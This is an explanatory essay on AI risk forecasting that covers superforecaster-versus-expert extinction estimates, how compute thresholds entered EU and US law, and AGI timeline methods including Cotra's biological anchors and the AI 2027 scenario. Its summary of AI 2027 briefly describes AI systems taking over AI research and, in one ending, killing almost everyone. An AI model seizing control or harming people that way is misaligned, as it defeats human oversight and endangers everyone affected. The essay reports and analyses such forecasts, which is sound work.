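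The experts gave all four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, each outcome favours the experts by the ratio of the two groups' probabilities, which ranges from about 2 to 4. The ratios multiply to about 65, but that would be the combined ratio only if the outcomes were independent. All four followed from the same surprisingly fast improvement in language models, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

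The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Expecting technology to change slowly served the superforecasters badly on AI but better on climate technology, a difference hidden by the two groups' similar overall accuracy.

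None of this shows whose extinction forecast is better. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so a reader can't simply trust whichever side the most accurate people were on. Most of the questions also concerned unlikely or slow events, for which assuming no change works best, and a forecaster who assumes no change could do well on such questions for years and still miss a sudden disaster.

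Even waiting until 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the experts gave it 97%. Survival would therefore be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by a factor of 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of eight, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

The errors about AI progress matter to one part of the argument, because someone who now expects powerful AI sooner than before has to allow for more years of danger before 2100. A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes, since participants answered it on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070.

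| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The first row differs from the earlier table because it includes only people who answered the later survey. That survey did not define extinction or say that AI had to cause it, so the rows are not perfectly comparable. Still, superforecasters who granted that AGI would come by 2070 were much less worried about this century than the experts were. Correcting their view of AI progress might raise their estimate severalfold without bringing it near the experts'.

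### A larger panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, regularly surveying more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly shows how their opinions change, as with the timelines FRI revisited in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. LEAP's experts are not mainly specialists in catastrophe. One of the project's researchers said in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that FRI usually studies risk in separate projects, for which it can choose people who know a particular danger well.

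In the May and June 2026 wave, the median expert gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts gave 12%. So one panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress differ nearly as much as the two groups' estimates did in the tournament. Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower figure than the 2022 experts gave without assuming any particular pace, although AI had advanced much faster in the meantime than the 2022 experts expected.

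On some other questions in the same wave, the groups barely differed, and on one the superforecasters were more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both superforecasters and experts gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. Superforecasters evidently take some kinds of harm from AI seriously, but in 2022 they doubted that it would kill a tenth of humanity or more.

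LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI. In 2025 they gave a median probability of 60% that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Bazir reports that they gave 20% for 2030. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came in November 2026. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, the 20% would imply about a 5% chance of success by November 2026. The experts seem to have expected progress to speed up later, which would make the implied chance even lower.

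An event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, so this result alone would not discredit the panel. But the panel, whose members were selected for their knowledge of AI, erred in the same direction as the forecasts for the mathematics tests and the Olympiad. That is a good reason to give more weight to LEAP's estimates for rapid progress than to those for slow progress. It doesn't show that the 10% is right, because the ability to prove a theorem doesn't imply the ability to kill 800 million people.

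### Knowledge, selection and worldview

AI experts know more about AI, and their better forecasts of its test scores suggest that this knowledge helps. But in 2022 the two groups were fairly close on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They differed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Knowing how neural networks work is less useful for forecasting growth, which also depends on regulation, investment and how quickly people adopt new technology.

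The choice of respondents probably explains some of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about AI more than most. FRI found experts partly by asking its professional contacts to pass on the invitation, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample. LEAP's lower figures are consistent with the 2022 experts having been unusually worried.

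Selection could also have narrowed the gap. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the most sceptical superforecasters may be missing too. The experts' 3% for extinction is also not far from the 5% that AI Impacts got from a much broader sample, though its question included disempowerment. Selection probably doesn't explain why the two groups disagreed, though it may explain why the gap was so large.

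Another explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past, while experts reason about how a new technology might behave. The follow-up partly supports this. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group trusted more. Relying on base rates has an excellent record on elections and wars, but there is no obvious base rate for the arrival of machines more capable than people.

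But the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Extinction has happened often if the reference class is the arrival of a more intelligent species, but never if it is new technologies. Forecasters can't tell from any record of past forecasts which class AI belongs to, so they have to choose based on their broader view of the world.

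Some evidence suggests that the disagreement reflects broader views about risk. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. They may see civilisation as fragile, or they may expect AI to make the other dangers worse. Karger would like to ask participants how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. If people who worry about AI also think the Cold War nearly ended in catastrophe, their disagreement with the sceptics is not mainly about AI.

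Differences in reference class and worldview seem to explain more of the gap than differences in technical knowledge do. They explain why the disagreement persisted after 80 hours of work, and why it remains when both sides assume that powerful AI will arrive. Technical knowledge still matters for judging when powerful AI will arrive, and that timing matters a good deal because the question ends in 2100.

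### Whom to ask

A commissioned risk estimate can depend mostly on whom the client chooses to ask. These are FRI's medians for 2100 from the tournament and the follow-up.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16 people) | Extinction from AI | 0.088% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up (11) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5) | Extinction from AI | 0.24% |
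| All superforecasters (88) | Extinction from AI | 0.38% |
| All AI experts (29) | Extinction from AI | 3% |
| Concerned participants in the follow-up (11) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |

The highest figure is more than 200 times the lowest, and the slightly different outcomes can't account for much of that. Before seeing any answers, a funder could defend choosing any of these groups, because superforecasters have the best general record, experts know the subject, and people who predict others well may also be good at predicting the world. Once the results are public, though, anyone can tell roughly what number each group will give, so a funder who then asks only "the experts" or only "the best forecasters" has largely chosen the conclusion.

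Averaging the two groups' forecasts doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose the weights. Karger also warns that both groups could be wrong in the same direction, so the truth may not lie between their estimates. He recommends trying both sets of numbers to see whether the decision changes. When Matt Clancy analysed whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the dangers, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. A government that would act only on a catastrophe risk above 5% would act if it used the AI experts' 12%, but not if it used the superforecasters' 2.13%.

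For some decisions, it hardly matters which group is consulted. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks.

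## Where do compute thresholds get their numbers?

A government that doesn't want to choose between the superforecasters' 2% and the AI experts' 12% can instead base its rules on the amount of computation used to train a model, but someone still has to choose the threshold. The European Union, California and, for a while, the US federal government have used such thresholds.

### What the laws count

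A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text that engineers have divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The standard estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

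Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Legal line | FLOP | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
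| General-purpose model, EU guidelines | 10^23 | above | above |
| Presumed "systemic risk", EU AI Act | 10^25 | below | above |
| US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 10^26 | below | below |
| Frontier model, California's SB 53 | 10^26 | below | below |

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

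A compute threshold is a total number of operations, not a number per second. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly described the American threshold as 10^26 calculations "each second", a rate that would require about 320 billion A100s running at once.

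People also disagree about which operations to count. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. The choice makes no difference for most models, but a main run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the EU's threshold by their method and, with another 14% for fine-tuning, slightly above it by the Act's.

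### How 10^26 and 10^25 entered the law

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold but made no definite recommendation. It said that no rigorous method could determine in advance whether a model would be dangerous, and that no general model so far appeared dangerous enough to need such regulation. It also suggested exempting models below "(say)" 10^26 so that academics and small companies could be sure the rules did not apply to them. It estimated that this much computing would cost around $100 million or more.

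President Biden used the same number three months later in Executive Order 14110. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how they were protecting the model and share their safety test results. Senator Ted Cruz, a critic of the order, cites a Politico report in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that staff at the research organisation RAND wrote substantial drafts for the White House and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the threshold. The report may indicate who helped write the section, but it doesn't explain why they chose 10^26.

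The size of the largest models at the time is a better explanation. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and reported a rumour that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the rumour was right, the order would cover models trained with about five times as much compute as GPT-4, and by July 2024 nobody had officially reported one. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* interprets the order's basic aim as making sure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talked to the government about their plans. A threshold slightly above those companies' existing models would achieve that whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 50%.

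The order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler doubted whether this made sense, because researchers had little evidence on how compute relates to a model's abilities in biology.

The EU lowered its compute threshold during the negotiations. On 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) still set it at 10^26, with a separate test of 10,000 business users. By 7 December, the compromise text had 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), and a political agreement followed the next day. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators had discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range, and that the idea of using compute had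 entered the debate late.

Outsiders who wanted a different number argued mostly about cost and coverage. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) recommended strict rules starting at 10^24, arguing that even the heaviest proposed requirements would cost only 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The day after the agreement, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) objected that 10^25 was too high, because only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it.

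That narrow coverage seems intentional. The European Commission's official FAQ says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. The AI Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, as capabilities that match or exceed theirs. The strictest rules covered a handful of existing models at 10^25 and would probably have covered none at 10^26.

Neither number appears to come from an estimate of risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, finds no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Both make sense as descriptions of the technology in 2023, with the European threshold around the level of the largest models and the American threshold just above it. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds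 represents only about 20 months of growth.

State Senator Scott Wiener came closest to giving a reason based on risk when he defended SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a development cost of at least $100 million. He wrote that the threshold excluded many models that "based on current evidence, lack the ability to cause critical harm". Tests of existing models can support excluding those models, but they can't show that danger begins at 10^26, because no publicly available model had been trained with that much compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

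Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 in September 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold. The law counts compute used for fine-tuning towards the total and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature also used 10^26 in the RAISE Act, along with a computing cost of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, so the federal threshold behind the states' number was no longer in force. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes an order that Trump issued in 2026 to give the government early knowledge of what frontier models can do, especially in finding security flaws.

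A different purpose can produce a much lower number. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that both Llama models exceed. Legislators who want companies to report on their next models can set the threshold above current ones, but campaigners who think current models are already close to dangerous have to set it below them.

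### The case for a crude measure

In general, more compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors bring more abilities, and more abilities bring more risk. But none of these links is tight, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures risk well. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

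Supporters of compute thresholds defend compute as an easily measured first filter. A company can calculate it before training starts, and the owner of a data centre can check it without seeing the model's design. A company that uses less compute to avoid the rules normally ends up with a weaker model. Most small companies also can't afford enough compute to fall under the rules. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap rented chips and leaving out staff and failed experiments.

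They agreed that risk estimates would track danger more closely than compute does, but rejected them as a first filter because nobody can yet measure risk easily or early enough. So lawmakers trying to identify dangerous models use compute as a proxy.

Under this scheme, crossing the compute threshold is a reason to examine a model, and the findings should determine which safeguards it needs. Heim and Koessler compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, which impose extra duties at 45 million monthly users without implying that a platform with 44 million is harmless. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the 10^25 threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. This can spare harmless large models the extra obligations, but a dangerous model below the threshold is covered only if the Commission notices and designates it.

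### Hooker's case against it

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere when she wrote her paper, thinks the link between compute and risk is too unstable even for this role. She points out that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Much of the improvement comes from better data and training methods, which a compute threshold doesn't account for.

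Parameters aren't the same as compute, since a developer can train a small model on more text. But another of her examples still holds when measured in compute. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so C = 6ND gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It outperforms Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, and Meta released it only seven months later.

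Hooker accepts that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data. But these effects appear far below 10^25, so they can't explain why the threshold is set there. She regards the thresholds as precautions against unknown future dangers, and wants governments to say which dangers they mean.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about the limited role of thresholds. They have a point, because her examples show that compute is bad at ranking models of different designs, which a first filter doesn't need to do as long as it avoids missing the dangerous ones. All the models in those examples are also well below the EU's threshold. But the reply holds only while dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models and regulators adjust the threshold before those abilities spread to smaller ones.

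Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with one set each year at a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. It would also lose some of the certainty that made compute attractive, because a company planning a training run would not know how large its competitors' models would be. And if every developer's models became more dangerous, the threshold would still cover the same share of them.

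The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047, conceded to ABC News that thresholds may not capture exactly what regulators want, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face considered the measure a good-faith proposal that was already becoming obsolete. Jernite also worried that it ignores how many people use a model. A widely used small model may affect society more than a huge experimental one.

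### More ability from less training

As algorithms improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a developer could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. The law would not cover the new model, even though it would be as capable as the ones the law was written for. At the same time, cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more models over the threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested reducing it by a formula as models improved on standard tests, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation.

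Distillation is a more direct problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires many of the same abilities with much less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep capable models below the thresholds. The Commission has partly addressed this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), developers must include the original model's compute when they calculate the total for a distilled version. A company can easily do this for its own models, but if it distils a competitor's model, it may have to guess how much compute the original used.

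Computation at run time is the hardest of the three to fit into the law. Many recent models perform better when they generate long chains of reasoning or try a problem several times before answering. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. But adding run-time computation to the total would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer used it. Ord also sees limits to the effect, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual run-time computation.

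Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's limit, could then perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements, but also expected the main run to remain decisive for the foreseeable future. They wrote before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. On this point Hooker's warning has held up better than their expectation, though compute still indicates which companies have the resources to build the most capable models.

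The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which became famous in January 2025, was a practical test of the EU's threshold. R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek's rise had led EU policymakers to consider updating the threshold.

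### The numbers that a threshold requires

Few people would have had reason to count the models above exactly 10^25 FLOP if the EU had not chosen that figure. Hacker's objection depended on such a count, which came to perhaps three or four models in December 2023. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model on the EU market, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported that it crossed the threshold. Outsiders had estimated that a few others had crossed it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The size of the regulated group therefore depended mostly on outsiders' guesses.

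Regulators also need to know how many models they will have to supervise, which creates demand for forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many models will have exceeded each compute threshold by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

The paper forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year, and warns that this could overwhelm regulators and burden many more companies. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number of models. These forecasts are easier to check than a p(doom), but they estimate the workload a rule creates rather than the danger that prompted it.

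By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an updated threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026, describes amendments that lawmakers adopted in May 2026 to address practical problems such as missing technical standards. A regulator can't choose a single number that satisfies both the argument for a lower threshold from DeepSeek's success and the argument for a higher one from the growing number of models expected to pass 10^25.

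The first threshold has also led officials to propose others. In 2025 the Commission needed a rule for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised it to 10^23. The Commission associates that amount with models of about a billion parameters, and by C = 6ND such a model would reach it after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. So this number, too, came from the size of models. Pinsent Masons reported a proposal for another threshold, one third of 10^25 FLOP, for companies that modify someone else's model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could also treat compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen some harm, a use that the threshold's inventors had not discussed.

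All these thresholds depend on compute estimates that developers have to supply. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* explains that companies judge for themselves whether they have crossed the 10^25 threshold. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) sets out two methods for estimating compute. One uses the model's architecture, as C = 6ND does, and the other uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

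The second method also requires knowing how close to full speed the chips ran. Suppose a company runs 10,000 A100 chips for ten weeks. At full speed they would perform 1.9 × 10^25 operations, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, the total is 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, while at 60% it is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it. The company can look up the percentage in its own records, but an outsider usually has to assume one.

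These estimates now have legal consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### Do developers stay below the line?

Companies have some reason to avoid the thresholds. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that a developer who crosses one will "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". But if The Future Society's estimate is even roughly right, compliance costs little compared with building the model, and a company competing for the best model would lose far more by training a weaker one than by complying. The incentive to stay below a threshold is probably strongest for developers who would only slightly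 exceed it.

If developers were designing around the threshold, many models would use just under 10^25 FLOP of compute and few would use just over it. Economists look for the same pattern in declared incomes around a tax threshold. A single model below the threshold is weak evidence. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of that amount, and its developers had a more obvious reason to limit compute, since US export controls restricted the chips they could buy. Companies also distil models because small ones are cheaper to run.

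Silence about compute is just as ambiguous. Inflection-2 was the only officially reported case in July 2024, but the EU's duty to notify did not yet apply, and developers also keep such details from competitors. Meta, by contrast, published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama model that month, less than two weeks after the AI Act appeared in the EU's official journal. The figure was nearly four times the EU's threshold.

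The Commission can look for a cluster of models below the 10^25 threshold more easily than outsiders can. Companies have to notify it only about models above the threshold, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the technical documentation for smaller general-purpose models must also cover the computing resources used in training. Developers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from most of the paperwork.

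## What happens to timeline forecasts when people want a date?

A legislator can write an amount of computation into a law, but most people who ask about the future of AI want a year. Someone who hears only a year doesn't learn what the forecaster expects to happen then, how likely they think other years are, or why they chose that year to represent the whole range.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving.

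| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. A reporter could truthfully give either as the forecaster's date, although the forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

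If 2027 ends without it and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster has to divide the remaining chances by 0.8 so that they add up to 100%. The total becomes 46% by the end of 2030 and 56% by the end of 2031, so the median is now 2031. The mode is now 2028. Both dates are a year later than before, and a newspaper might well report a delay, even though the forecaster's original view of the future hasn't changed.

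### From the brain to a year

Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to want a date for very powerful AI, because it affected when to spend money on AI safety. Grants were urgent if such AI was 15 years away, but later donors could probably spend the money better if it was a century away. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation, circulated a long draft report on "biological anchors" to inform its grants. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

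Cotra began with Carlsmith's estimate for the foundation that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. A person has lived for a billion seconds by about age 32, so growing up takes roughly 10^15 × 10^9, or 10^24, operations. This was her lowest anchor, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children. Her highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations. The anchors in between mostly concerned the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a probability distribution for the computation required with the methods of 2020.

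To turn this into a date, Cotra projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the requirement is 10^33 operations and a dollar buys 10^17. Training would cost $10^16, about a hundred times the world's annual output. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years and computing prices halve every two and a half, the cost falls to $100 billion after about 23 years, in 2043. Every tenfold increase in the requirement adds about four and a half years. The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, or about 77 years at these rates, so the date depends heavily on the anchors' weights, which Cotra had to choose by judgment.

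Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because AI had progressed quickly and partly because she was now using a less demanding definition. AI that could automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, even if it couldn't yet do every other job.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected in 2021 that knowing how much computation the brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much an AI would need, because the two use computation so differently and nobody knows which algorithms researchers will invent. He also recalled an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, which is where Cotra's median fell. The objection to the anchors is strong, but it doesn't lead to another date, and a grant-maker still has to decide how urgently to spend. Cotra's method at least lets critics change an anchor or a weight and see how the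 date changes.

The foundation's dates also influenced people outside it. In 2021, Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a median forecast of 2060. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that this was roughly the view Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had published.

### Why the authors chose 2027

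Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known timeline of recent years, which was published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, become superintelligent by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project.

When the group started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had made the story more readable, wrote in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that the group kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance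 of things going that fast or faster. This is consistent with 2027 being the most likely year, as the table above shows.

Demand for a dramatic date doesn't seem to have produced the 2027 in the story's title. Kokotajlo had held that median since December 2022, more than two years before the story came out. But the title did affect what people noticed. In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that it led many readers to focus on the date, more than the group had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. The New York Times ran Douthat's (2025) *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The group's launch material also included a median of 2032 from the forecasting company FutureSearch, which had adapted the same models, but that number was in neither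 the title nor the headline.

Within weeks, nearly a million people had visited the story's website, and its authors had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and the newsletter Faster, Please! reprints what he told Douthat: "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The worries Vance had just listed were about cybersecurity and attacks on communications, with no mention of 2027. This is good evidence that the story reached a senior politician, but not that the date influenced him.

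### A curve that reaches infinity

The story was based on a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the best engineers' programming work faster and more cheaply. The forecast relied heavily on measurements by METR, which tests AI models by giving them software tasks and comparing their success with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In early 2025 the longest was about 15 minutes.

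To get a date from this, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be and how fast it will grow. Lifland required ten years of human work. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, that is about 80,000 times longer than 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the wait is 73 months, until 2031. The authors also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve the wait is

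4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months,

which ends in 2028. (The full model also had AI speeding up its own development, which brings both dates forward.)

After spending weeks examining the code, the physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. As the number of doublings grows without limit, the formula above approaches 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. A forecaster could begin with AI that manages only nanosecond tasks, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get superhuman coders before the end of 2029.

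METR's data could not show which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters' preferred version of the model had a similar problem. It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on a test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

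Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their model was the least bad available. A revised version gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, and still a 25–40% chance of them by the end of 2027. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model.

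He still believes in acceleration, and by 2026 he gave it a 90% probability. He told Filan that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and that a curve can only reach infinity by accelerating. To choose the rate, he asked himself how much harder it is to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks than from 100-year to 500-year tasks, without checking how his answer would affect the curve. That was a sensible way to avoid choosing a number for its result, but the rate is still a personal judgment. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting this rate and the wide disagreement about how long a horizon is enough.

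### The dates move, in both directions

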